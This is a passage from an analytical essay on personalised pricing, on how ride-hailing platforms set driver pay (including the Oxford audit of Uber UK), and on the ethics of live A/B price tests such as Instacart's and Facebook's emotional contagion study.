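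In the milk example, the shop gets all the benefit, because Alex pays exactly what the milk is worth to him and Bill loses his $15 surplus. Real companies can't know exactly what each customer would pay, and CCIA points out that a store unsure of a customer's limit will often charge less than its best guess to avoid losing the sale. If the shop charges Alex $3 to be safe, he gains. Customers may therefore do worse under an accurate system than an inaccurate one, although in some of Dubé and Misra's simulations, taking data away from the company left customers with even less surplus.

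Defenders can also appeal to consent, since Bill agreed to pay $20. If Alex had caught a one-day sale at $4 that Bill missed, Bill would have had no complaint against Alex, and defenders can argue that he has none when the prices are personalised.

Jerod Coker and Jean-Manuel Izaret go further in *Progressive Pricing* (2021), defending prices that rise with a buyer's ability to pay. This is appealing because, on the logarithmic assumption, a $40 charge reduces the wellbeing of Ana, who earns $20,000, as much as a $200 charge reduces that of Ben, who earns $100,000. They would therefore make the same sacrifice if each paid the same share of income. People already accept something similar from colleges, which ask applicants about their family's finances and reduce the fees of those with less.

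### The case against

One objection is that personalised pricing can be exploitative, meaning that the seller takes unfair advantage of a buyer's weak position. The rushed parent still benefits from the sale, as the man with the generators would point out, because she would rather pay the high price than go without formula. But he brought generators to a place that had none, whereas the retailer already had the formula on sale and would have sold it to her at the ordinary price. The retailer's inference about her day only raises her bill. Exploitation is harder to allege when the same software gives a hesitant customer a discount, unless the retailer funds that discount by charging a desperate customer more.

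The privacy objection concerns how the seller learned about her. She chose fast delivery to get formula quickly, and the retailer used that choice against her in a negotiation she didn't know was happening. In ordinary haggling both sides conceal their limits, but here the shop conceals its own and estimates hers. Even accurate and harmless inferences might lead people to behave defensively, such as by avoiding the "lowest price first" button in case it marks them out, or using it constantly in case it earns them a coupon. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank in Washington, considers such pricing intrusive and wants the FTC to restrict what businesses do with personal data, because disclosure alone would leave the practice in place.

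Prices that depend on the service rather than the person avoid much of this problem. In the Liftago simulation, charging every rider more for a faster pickup raised the platform's profit by up to 0.9 percent over uniform pricing. This required no personal data and slightly increased consumer surplus. Buchholz and colleagues note that the profit increase is about two thirds of what the platform could gain by knowing each rider's impatience. But if the platform also knew each rider's sensitivity to price, it could gain 8 percent, about nine times as much, so a company has a good commercial reason to want the data.

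Steinberg's objection from equal standing would still apply if the company had permission to collect its data. Imagine a letter in which a shop honestly tells Bill that his price for some DVDs is $40 because it calculates that he will pay that much, and that Alex's price is $16 because she has less money. Steinberg adapts this letter from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who used similar ones to argue that a policy can equalise people's resources while insulting them. A pensioner's bus discount doesn't have this effect, because anyone can see who qualifies and why. PBS's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) quotes Ferguson making the related point that shoppers who see a listed price expect everyone else to see it too.

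This objection seems stronger against secret surcharges than against discounts. Many people would welcome Alex's letter if it came with a coupon. Her objection might be that the shop, unlike the college, decided what she could afford without asking her.

The last objection is that personalised pricing can make shopping around pointless. Steinberg argues that markets are supposed to leave customers better off, and do so by letting them look elsewhere when they dislike a price. If every seller knows and charges the most Bill will pay, he must pay that price or go without. He still gets his milk, but he never has money left over from a good deal to spend on something new.

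The argument is weakest where it assumes that rival sellers would all charge Bill the most he will pay. If two shops know that he will pay $20 for the same milk, either can win his business by charging $19, and the other can then offer $18. CCIA cites theoretical work by Mark Armstrong and John Vickers in which companies that can identify a rival's customers send them special offers, which pushes prices down. Steinberg replies that personalised pricing exists only where competition is already weak, so sellers have little reason to undercut one another. This is plausible for a town with one pharmacy but less so for DVDs.

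A more modest version of the objection applies even if sellers don't know everything. Posted prices let careful shoppers protect careless ones. When a newspaper or a neighbour reports that a shop is expensive, other shoppers learn what to expect there, and a shop that wants to attract bargain hunters has to lower its price for everyone. With personalised prices, shoppers learn little about their own price from a neighbour's bill, so each has to compare prices alone. The shop can also offer bargain hunters a discount while charging careless shoppers the same as before.

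### Ability to pay or lack of alternatives

Defenders of personalised pricing often imagine a rich customer paying more so that a poor one can buy, while critics often picture someone who pays more because she is in a hurry, poorly informed or without alternatives. A system that estimates willingness to pay may not distinguish between these reasons for paying more, because willingness to pay is high in every case.

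Suppose two people each value a course of tablets at $100. One lives near a second pharmacy that charges $40 and would pay $5 to avoid the trip there, so she will switch if the first pharmacy charges more than $45. The other has no car and no second pharmacy within reach, so he will pay up to $100. In the pharmacy's data, he and a rich man who doesn't bother to shop around both look like customers who don't worry about price, so software that maximises profit will charge both men more than her.

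Need causes a similar problem. Ana would pay at most $30 for her ride, which is 0.15 percent of her yearly income, and Ben would pay at most $50, which is 0.05 percent of his. Ana would give up three times the share of her income because she needs the ride three times as much. A company that charged each of them the maximum would charge Ben more, but it wouldn't be charging by ability to pay. If it were, Ana would pay $10 when Ben paid $50. The argument for progressive prices therefore doesn't justify charging people the most they would pay, even when both policies give the poorer person the lower price.

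The evidence about which of these drives real prices is mixed. At ZipRecruiter, small firms tended to get lower prices, which fits ability to pay, although bigger firms may also have more jobs to fill. Cohen and colleagues cite a test-preparation company that charged Asian Americans higher prices even after researchers accounted for income. They also note that one group might be willing to pay more than another for a loan or other product because its members like the product more, find it harder to search or bargain, don't know what competitors charge, or have less financial knowledge. All but the first of these reasons are disadvantages, and none is wealth. The Liftago estimates show who tolerates high fares but not why, so the riders who lost half their surplus could include both executives and people who had no night bus to take.

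Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) reports that the FTC's proposed policy on undisclosed personalised prices covers inferences about how likely a person is to compare prices, as well as how much they are willing to pay. Prices based on how likely people are to shop around are hard to defend as helping the poor, because people with little time, no car or a poor internet connection may compare prices least.

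A company could test whether its prices follow customers' ability to pay or their lack of alternatives. If they follow ability to pay, a customer who loses her job should see lower prices, wherever she lives. If they follow a lack of alternatives, prices should fall when a competitor opens nearby and rise when it closes, even if nobody's income has changed. Many systems probably respond to both, and the moral case for them weakens as the lack of alternatives has more effect on the price.

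## How platforms set pay and share out work

A ride-hailing company sets two prices for every trip, the rider's fare and the driver's pay. When Uber launched in the UK, it based the fare on distance and duration, kept a commission of 20 percent (later 25), and paid the driver the rest, so a higher fare also meant higher pay.

According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), Uber began to replace this rule in London in February 2023, and the new system had reached the rest of the country by summer. Uber now calculates each trip's fare and the driver's pay independently of each other, using the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that it doesn't disclose. Uber calls this dynamic pricing, but the bigger change for drivers was that their pay stopped following the fare. Fares can vary with demand even under a fixed commission,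 as they did in Houston in 2017.

Some American drivers had experienced an early version. *The Taking Economy* (Calo and Rosenblat, 2017) describes "upfront pricing", in which Uber paid drivers less than riders had paid without telling drivers about the gap. Uber made the practice more transparent in May 2017. David Weil (2026), an economist who was the lead expert witness for Massachusetts in its case against Uber and Lyft, says that both companies separated rider fares from driver pay around the time they went public. Setting the two prices independently let them control their margin on every ride.

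### One trip on three days

Suppose a driver makes the same 20-minute trip on three different days. The table compares her pay under a 25 percent commission with her pay when the company sets it separately from the rider's fare.

| Day | Fare | Pay with a 25% commission | Pay set separately | Take rate when set separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | £12 | £9 | £12 | 0% |
| Ordinary afternoon | £15 | £11.25 | £11.25 | 25% |
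| Wet evening | £24 | £18 | £12 | 50% |
| All three | £51 | £38.25 | £35.25 | 31% |

On the wet evening, riders will pay £24, but many drivers are waiting nearby and one of them will accept the trip for £12. The company keeps the other £12. On the quiet morning it keeps nothing, perhaps because it doesn't want to lose the rider to a competitor.

The take rate, the share of the fare that the company keeps, averages 25 percent across the three trips, the same as the old commission. But the company now keeps £15.75 instead of £12.75, or 24 percent more, because it takes its highest percentage from the largest fare. A company can therefore truthfully say that its average take rate hasn't changed while it keeps considerably more of the money.

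### The Oxford audit

UK drivers can't easily check whether this is happening to them. Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' earnings reports and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024 it began showing drivers a weekly average take rate, but not the rate for each trip.

Binns and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Oxford, obtained drivers' data from Uber using data protection law, which entitles people in the UK to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made the requests on behalf of 258 drivers. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver, and the files together covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers and organisers helped decide what the researchers should measure.

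Drivers' average pay for all the time they were logged in and available, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Among 114 drivers with data throughout both years, Binns and colleagues found that 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The average for all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07, presumably before adjusting for inflation, since the researchers describe this drop as the larger of the two. Drivers whose pay rose had earned about as much before 2023 as those whose pay fell, and the two groups didn't clearly differ in experience or hours. Those whose pay rose tended to accept a slightly higher proportion of the trips Uber offered them.

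The mean take rate stayed at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the rider had paid. Uber's surplus (fares minus drivers' pay) for each hour that drivers spent on trips rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. As in the invented example, Uber was taking larger shares of larger fares.

The 38 percent probably overstates the effect of the new system. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was only 20 percent in the first year. Binns and colleagues adjust pay for inflation but don't report doing the same for the surplus, although prices rose steeply between the two periods. Uber must also pay its other costs from the surplus.

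They also found that drivers earned less per minute on trips where Uber took a larger cut, even though riders paid more. Sorting trips by Uber's cut would produce some of this pattern even if fares and pay varied at random, because a large cut usually means a high fare, low pay or both. But the pattern couldn't occur under a fixed commission.

The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who sign up with a campaign group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Binns and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and say they can't isolate the new system's effect on pay because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports a similar estimate by the consultancy Oxera, that real hourly pay for affected UK drivers fell by £3.44. Worker Info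 Exchange's international arm commissioned that estimate for a lawsuit, so it isn't independent support.

The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber said it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". Uber also said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The audit's mean take rate is consistent with Uber's claim of a stable average, so the dispute is about whether the mean is the right measure.

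### Which hours count as work

Uber pays drivers from when they set off to collect a passenger until they drop the passenger off. An employment tribunal decided that drivers are also working while they are logged in and available to take a trip, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2021. Uber changed some of its practices but still doesn't pay for waiting.

From 2020 to 2024, the drivers in the audit earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's. Both figures are based on the same pay, before fuel, insurance and repairs. They differ because the tribunal counts waiting as time given to the company, while Uber treats it as the driver's own. There is a good argument for the tribunal's view, because idle cars make quick pickups possible. The argument is less convincing for a driver who sits at home with three rival apps open and turns down most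 of the jobs they offer.

The definition also affects how much pay seems to have fallen in 2023. Real hourly pay fell by 14 percent on the tribunal's definition but only 3 percent on Uber's, from £37.01 to £35.91. Dividing one measure by the other suggests that the paid share of drivers' time fell from about 60 percent to 53 percent. On that rough calculation, longer waits accounted for about four fifths of the fall on the tribunal's definition, and lower pay for driving accounted for the rest.

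*Labor Market Equilibration*, a study on Uber's website that covers American cities, found that a sudden change in fares moved drivers' hourly earnings in the same direction for only about eight weeks. Earnings then returned to their old level, mainly because the share of time that drivers spent carrying passengers changed. This suggests that a cut in pay per trip should drive some people away and shorten the waits of those who stay. In the UK the waits lengthened, so there was probably another cause as well. Drivers who took part in the audit blamed a recruitment drive, and higher fares may have put off some riders.

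Weil argues that extra drivers cost the company almost nothing, because they buy their own fuel and aren't paid while they wait. He compares this to a restaurant with unpaid cooks and waiters lined up out back, where the owner can offer each job to whoever will do it for the least money. If the company had to pay drivers for waiting, it would have a reason to care how many were idle.

The take rate is open to the same kind of dispute. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who analysed 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas. The drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar in Uber's early years and about 60 cents around 2019. By 2026, Uber's average take rate had passed 50 percent in many American cities. Uber calculates a lower rate by first deducting insurance and third-party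 fees. Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver and found that Uber's reported insurance and operating expenses ranged from $13.75 to $50 per trip. The day, time and type of service didn't explain the differences, but the expenses were higher when the fare was higher and when the driver's pay was lower. This pattern is hard to explain if the expenses reflect the risk of each trip. Three drivers can't represent the whole country, so the pattern within those 100 trips is better evidence than the national trend.

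### Why the audit doesn't contradict the Houston study

Castillo estimated that surge pricing in Houston made riders better off and drivers slightly worse off. An Oxford team found that UK riders paid more after 2023 and most of the drivers it followed earned less. Both findings can be right because the studies looked at different changes.

Castillo changed only how fares were set and left the drivers' percentage fixed, whereas Binns and colleagues compared real pay before and after Uber ended the fixed percentage. It can therefore be true both that riders benefit when fares vary and that drivers suffer when their pay no longer varies with fares.

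The periods matter too, because Castillo's estimates assume that Uber set fares to suit riders. According to Weil, Uber and Lyft kept prices low in their early years to build a customer base, while investors tolerated the losses, and later sought larger margins. Estimates that assume fares suit riders may therefore fit Houston in 2017 but be unreliable for London in 2023.

### Is it wage discrimination?

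In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal objects to how platforms set pay as well as to its level. She criticises paying people different hourly amounts for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on factors such as workers' location and behaviour, supply and demand. Her definition of algorithmic wage discrimination includes decisions about who gets which jobs. If one driver gets two £10 trips in an hour and another gets one, the first earns twice as much at the same rate per trip.

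Kala (2025) compares the practice to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. The most profitable pay follows a rule that mirrors the one for prices:

(value − pay) / pay = 1 / elasticity

Here value is what the trip brings in before the company pays the driver, and elasticity is the percentage by which acceptances rise when pay rises 1 percent. If a trip is worth £20, the company should offer £16 to drivers with an elasticity of 4 and £10 to drivers with an elasticity of 1. A driver with a day job can refuse a bad offer, so he gets £16, while a driver who needs rent money tonight accepts almost anything and gets £10.

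American law mostly lets companies pay workers different rates for the same work, provided that they obey minimum-wage law and don't discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Dubal argues that the practice still violates the spirit of equal pay for equal work. In several years of studying California drivers, she found that those who depended most on the income often compared the work to gambling. She thinks large companies shouldn't impose that sort of risk on workers as a condition of the job. Lyft estimates that 73 percent of its American drivers belong to racial minorities, so the burden also falls unevenly. Dubal wants a ban that workers can't sign away, because she doubts that disclosure would help much when the pay formulas keep changing.

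It is unclear how much pay is set person by person. WFDD (2023), a public radio station, describes two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs at slightly different pay. They could only guess why. In 2021, Uber called suggestions that it varied prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". But Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors in 2024 about targeting "different trips to different drivers based on their preferences or based on behavioral patterns". That statement is about who gets which trip. Dubal counts this as part of pay, but Uber may not.

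Binns and colleagues tested how predictable pay was by training models on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its length and time of day. A model trained on 2021 data explained 84 percent of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 data and tested on 2023 did far worse than guessing the average, so what drivers had learned about which trips paid well had probably become much less useful. But a model trained on 2023 data explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024. Pay under the new system was therefore largely predictable, and drivers might learn its patterns if Uber kept them unchanged for long enough. Because only 11 percent of the variation was unexplained, there is some limit on how much pay could depend on the individual driver. That 11 percent could still include differences that matter to someone on a low income, because much of the total variation exists only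 because some trips are longer than others.

Dubal's definition covers even a surge that raises everybody's pay for ten minutes. The equal-pay objection seems weak in that case, but much stronger when two drivers on the same corner get different offers because one has a record of accepting low ones. The gambling objection applies whenever people can't tell what an evening's work will earn, whether or not personal data is used. There is better evidence for this unpredictability than for Uber tailoring pay to individuals.

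### Flexibility and matching

The platforms' main defence is flexibility. Weil quotes Tony West, Uber's chief legal officer, who wants people to be able to choose work that fits around their lives and says independent workers can have benefits without losing that freedom. Dubal found that many drivers took up the work to escape rigid schedules. Calo and Rosenblat, sharp critics of Uber, accept that platforms create income for people who can't work an ordinary shift.

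Weil agrees that drivers value flexibility but disputes that they have to give up employment rights to get it, since no law stops a company from offering its employees flexible hours. He adds that Uber and Lyft need drivers who come and go, to expand the supply when a concert ends and shrink it afterwards. In New York City, both companies pay 25 percent above the minimum wage for all of drivers' time and expenses, and have kept the same business model. However, a company that pays for waiting has a reason to limit how many drivers log in, so some may lose the freedom to start whenever they like.

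Employee status wouldn't settle the dispute over individualised pay either. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* notes that the American minimum wage is low and that the law has exceptions for waiting time. Uber and Lyft could therefore employ their drivers and still personalise any pay above the minimum.

Platforms can also argue that pay should steer drivers to the trips riders need, which a fixed share of the fare can do badly. If fares double for twenty minutes, a driver who accepts an hour-long trip earns double pay for the whole hour, while a driver who accepts a short trip soon has to look for another. Drivers then have a reason to refuse short trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* shows that adding a surge bonus to drivers' pay gives better incentives than multiplying their pay, and that Uber's newer additive system comes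 close to the ideal. If the company multiplies fares but adds a bonus like this to pay, pay can't be a constant percentage of the fare.

Agreeing on the price in advance can also help. *Friend or Foe?* reports that drivers for a leading ride-hailing company drove less distance and took less time on flat-fare trips than on metered ones, presumably because a detour earned them nothing extra.

These are good reasons to separate pay from fares on particular trips, but they don't justify lowering drivers' overall share or hiding the company's share from them.

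### Full-time and part-time drivers

Flexibility is worth more to some drivers than to others. In *The effects of surge pricing on driver behavior in the ride-sharing market*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared drivers in two similar Chinese cities during the two months when only one had surge pricing. The platform they studied introduced it in Guangzhou on October 11, 2019, and in Shenzhen two months later. Christopher Tang, one of the researchers, gives the main figures, based on 4.4 million rides by 17,400 drivers, in the South China Morning Post article *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*

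Surge pricing raised drivers' average weekly earnings by 13.7 percent. But so many drivers worked during rush hour that they completed 8 percent fewer rides and earned 7 percent less per day. They made up for this by working 12 percent more days a week.

| | Part-time drivers | Full-time drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers | 74% | 26% |
| Usual working week | 1.4 days on average | More than 5 days on average |
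| Change in hours worked | +17% | −2% |
| Change in weekly earnings | +21.3% | −7.8% |

Part-timers gained mostly by working more. Their earnings per hour rose by only about 4 percent, while full-timers' fell by about 6 percent. UCLA Anderson Review explains that full-timers were already working about as many days as they could, so they couldn't make up the loss by adding days. It suggests that platforms could compensate their regular drivers with bonuses or lower commissions, or show drivers where the others are so they can avoid crowded areas.

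The Chinese platform paid drivers a fixed 80 percent of every fare, with no other incentives. Full-time drivers can therefore lose from surge pricing even when their pay rises in proportion to the fare. The policy would have looked like a success by average weekly earnings, because three quarters of the drivers counted were part-timers.

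## Testing prices and policies on live users

The study of surge pricing in China relied on a gap between two cities' launch dates, but a company can run its own comparison to learn what a new price will do. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to different versions of a product or price and compares what they do.

Suppose a company sells a box of cereal for $4.00 on its grocery app and is considering raising the price to $4.60. Each box costs the company $3.00. The software randomly assigns 10,000 shoppers to group A, who see the old price, and 10,000 to group B, who see the new one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should contain about the same mix of large families, hurried people and bargain hunters. If the groups buy different amounts, the price is probably the reason.

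After two weeks, 1,000 people in group A have bought a box and 900 in group B.

| Outcome measure | Group A ($4.00) | Group B ($4.60) | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes sold | 1,000 | 900 | A |
| Revenue | $4,000 | $4,140 | B |
| Profit | $1,000 | $1,440 | B |

The company can't tell from the data which measure to use. If demand falls in a straight line between the two prices, group B also has about $570 less consumer surplus than group A, which is more than the company's extra $440 of profit. A company that judges the test by profit has decided not to count the shoppers' loss. It should also choose the measure before the test starts, so that a manager can't pick whichever one favours the price she already wanted.

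The company also needs a rule for when to end the test, called a stopping rule. Analysts usually call a difference significant if the probability that chance alone would produce one that large is less than 5 percent. For 1,000 buyers against 900, that probability is under 2 percent. But the 5 percent standard assumes the company looks at the results once. If it looks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant difference, a change with no effect has about a 19 percent chance of appearing to have one.

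Stopping a test too early can also miss customers who leave later. A shopper who resents the new price may take three months to switch to another app, so a two-week test would count her as satisfied. A longer test would record her departure, but it would also keep group B paying $4.60.

Finally, somebody decides whether to launch the winning version for everyone. ZipRecruiter did so when it raised its fee for everyone after its price experiment. The launch decision usually matters far more to customers than the test. If the app has a million shoppers, charging them all $4.60 costs them about $57,000 of surplus every two weeks, a hundred times what group B lost.

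### What a purchase shows

A parent with no breakfast in the house may buy cereal at $4.60 while thinking the price is disgraceful. The company's data will show a sale. An A/B test measures what people put up with, which depends on how badly they need the product and what else they can buy.

A price test also can't measure what people think of a price difference they don't know about. Nobody in group B has been told that group A pays 60 cents less, so their purchases don't show whether they would accept the difference. In a September 2025 survey of 2,240 American adults, James reports, 72 percent of those who had used the grocery service Instacart in the past year said it shouldn't charge different users different prices for any reason. Some of them would probably make an exception for a student discount if asked. But Instacart's customers had been shopping in such price tests since 2023,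 and their purchases had given the company little warning of how they would react when they found out.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart lets people order groceries from local shops for delivery or pickup. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 percent, and assured retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

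According to the website, each shopper would see small changes on only a few products, but together these would form an "orthogonal array" of data. In such a design, the software varies each product's price independently of the others. With eggs and cereal, one group of shoppers might see both at the high price, another might see both at the low price, and two more might see one product at the high price and the other at the low price, with the products swapped between the two groups. The retailer can then use the same four groups to measure the response to both products.

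Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning economic think tank, investigated these tests with Consumer Reports, which tests products for its members, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation. In September 2025 they ran five tests of their own, covering three Safeway and two Target stores. For four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, picked the same store in the app and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time. For the fifth, volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and didn't buy anything. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, the researchers analysed the 193 whose records were complete and correct.

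The volunteers saw more than one price for 74 percent of the items. A dozen eggs at a Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. When an item had more than one price, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and at most 23 percent above it. Basket totals varied less, because people who saw a high price for one item often saw a low price for another.

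| Store | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

Groundwork Collaborative gives the average gap as about 7 percent, though a simple average of these five is closer to 6.

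The researchers also asked volunteers about their age, race, gender and income, and checked whether these were linked to the prices the volunteers saw. Any links they found could have been due to chance. With 193 people spread over five stores, they could easily have missed a small effect, and they didn't collect shopping histories at the Safeway stores. Still, the result is consistent with Instacart assigning prices at random.

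Instacart said it had done this. By its account, the software randomly assigned customers to groups by product category and store, then showed some slightly higher prices than before and others slightly lower ones. The company said it used no personal data and that retailers wanted to learn how sensitive shoppers were to price as a group, not individually. It added that only ten American retailers ran such tests, and that they did so to cut prices "where consumers care most". A retailer can also use the same results to raise prices where consumers care least.

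*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) contrasts the claim of randomness with Eversight's patents, which describe grouping customers by age, income and purchase history. Instacart replied that the patents use broad language to keep options open. A patent is weak evidence of what a company does, and the screenshots fit Instacart's account better.

Instacart's claim that retailers control their own prices held up less well. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding a charge to cover its own costs, and testing how large that charge should be. Instacart was therefore running the experiment on its own behalf at two of the five stores.

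Some shoppers saw the same price but a different discount. Everyone at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the app showed some of them an original price of $5.29 and others an original price of up to $5.59. Groundwork Collaborative couldn't find out why. If the groups had faced different prices before the sale, each original price might have been accurate. If not, the app was misleading some customers about how much they were saving, and choosing them at random wouldn't excuse that.

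The study came out on December 9, 2025. On December 22, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately because they had "missed the mark for some customers". The company also had political and regulatory reasons to stop. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least twelve members of Congress had written to the company or the FTC by then, and the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation.

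Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test discounts. In July 2026, it published pricing principles with an accompanying guide that rules out "individualized experiments on item prices" but keeps personalised coupons. This leaves a fairly large gap, because a retailer that lists cereal at $5 and sends a $1 coupon to a random half of its customers learns almost the same thing as one that tests $4 against $5. The promise may also depend on who owns Instacart, since DoorDash plans to buy the company for about $17 billion, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*.

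### The $1,200 figure

The study claimed that Instacart's tests could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative took Instacart's own estimate that such a household spends $363 per person a month on groceries, or $17,424 a year, and calculated seven percent of that, which is $1,220.

But the 7 percent is the gap between the highest and lowest totals. A household would lose $1,200 only if it always got the highest total and was compared with one that always got the lowest. At the Target in North Canton, nearly 63 percent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, 21 percent saw $87.91 and 13 percent saw the highest, $90.47. The average was about $86, roughly 2 percent above the lowest. If the software drew a new group for every order, a household there would pay about $350 a year more than one that always got the lowest total, and its chance of drawing the most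 expensive group for 52 weekly orders in a row would be practically zero.

Even the $350 figure is relative to what the luckiest shopper paid, rather than to prices without tests. Groundwork Collaborative had no record of prices before the tests, so it couldn't tell whether the tests had raised or lowered the average. In Seattle, 62 percent of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and the average was about $4.73. If $4.89 was the usual price, the test saved shoppers money on average. Instacart said that most customers see the standard price, while Gardner and Gedye reported that 92 percent of the Seattle shoppers would have paid more than the lowest total. Both can be true if the lowest prices were unusual discounts.

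Instacart called the $1,200 figure "flat out wrong", and it is wrong as an estimate of what a typical family loses. The study's summary describes it more accurately as a possible "cost swing", but the conclusion says that the tests could cost a household that much. A household could have been charged higher prices for longer if the software kept it in the same group throughout a test, but Instacart hasn't published enough detail to show how often that happened. The figure also leaves out any amount shoppers paid later because of what retailers learned from the tests.

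Albrecht (2025), in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, argues that random prices needn't hurt buyers. Suppose a shopper buys 10 − p boxes of a product each year when the price is p dollars. Her consumer surplus is (10 − p)²/2, which is $18 at a steady price of $4. If the price is $3 half the time and $5 the other half, her surplus averages $18.50, because she buys more when the price is low and less when it is high.

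The mathematics is right, but the result depends on her seeing both prices, being able to change how much she buys, and the average price staying the same. A parent who needs one tin of formula a week gains nothing from the variation. The average is also unlikely to stay the same for long, because the retailer runs the test to decide whether to change it. Albrecht calls his example "silly" and uses it only to show that stable prices aren't automatically better for consumers.

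### Experiments without consent

A test that does people little harm may still wrong them if they never agreed to take part. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that companies running A/B tests on social media don't ask users for consent and rarely tell them about the test, and it describes the risk as usually minimal. Comparing two shades of blue for a button, for example, is unlikely to harm anyone.

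Facebook's emotional contagion experiment made testing on live users a public controversy. For a week in January 2012, the company changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people, hiding some of the cheerful posts from one group and some of the gloomy posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two university researchers reported the results in 2014. People who saw fewer cheerful posts then used about one fewer cheerful word per thousand in their own posts. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, which many critics disputed, and the journal later published an expression of concern about users not being able to opt out.

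The average effect was tiny, but Facebook couldn't have known that in advance, and it had no way to exclude people who were already depressed. On the other hand, Facebook's software selects the posts people see every day. If the company had simply decided to show everyone fewer cheerful posts, the effect on people's moods could have been far larger, and perhaps nobody would have measured it.

Accepting an app's terms is poor evidence that a user agreed to a particular experiment, because she can't weigh up a test that the terms don't describe. But asking for permission before each test would be tiresome for users and could ruin the test. A shopper who knows the app has two prices for cereal will look for the lower one. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse, so their behaviour would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

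Companies have options between telling shoppers nothing and getting their full consent. Senator Chuck Schumer asked the FTC to require a prominent on-screen label when shoppers are in a pricing test, according to Senate Democrats. Where advance notice would distort the results, researchers can tell people afterwards. A retailer could also refund the difference to everyone who paid more than the lowest price, which would be at most 80 cents for the Washington eggs. This would move the cost of the experiment to the company that benefits from it. However, it wouldn't help people who had gone without eggs, and shoppers who came to expect refunds would start ignoring the higher price.

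### Do people object to the experiment or to what it tests?

Some objections to experiments seem inconsistent. The education company Pearson once randomly assigned students at different schools to software with or without encouraging messages. The experiment drew public criticism, though apparently nobody had objected when all of Pearson's software lacked such messages. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so a well-meaning company that skipped the test might have given everyone the worse version.

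Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first study, people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of the standard safety precautions. In one version he prints the list on doctors' badges, in another he puts it on posters, and in a third he randomly assigns patients to one method or the other to see which works better. Each participant read one version and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

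Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the areas they tried, and among health-care workers as well as the public. In the four studies where they analysed people's comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. When the director instead imposed one policy on everybody, also without asking anyone, fewer than 1 percent made this complaint.

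*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts. Giving everyone a dairy dessert or everyone a peanut dessert is a problem for 30 percent, but an experiment that assigns the two at random is a problem for 60 percent, even if nobody dislikes experiments.

Meyer and colleagues' results for seven scenarios show how well this could work. The table gives the percentage of people who rated each decision inappropriate.

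| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | A plus B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
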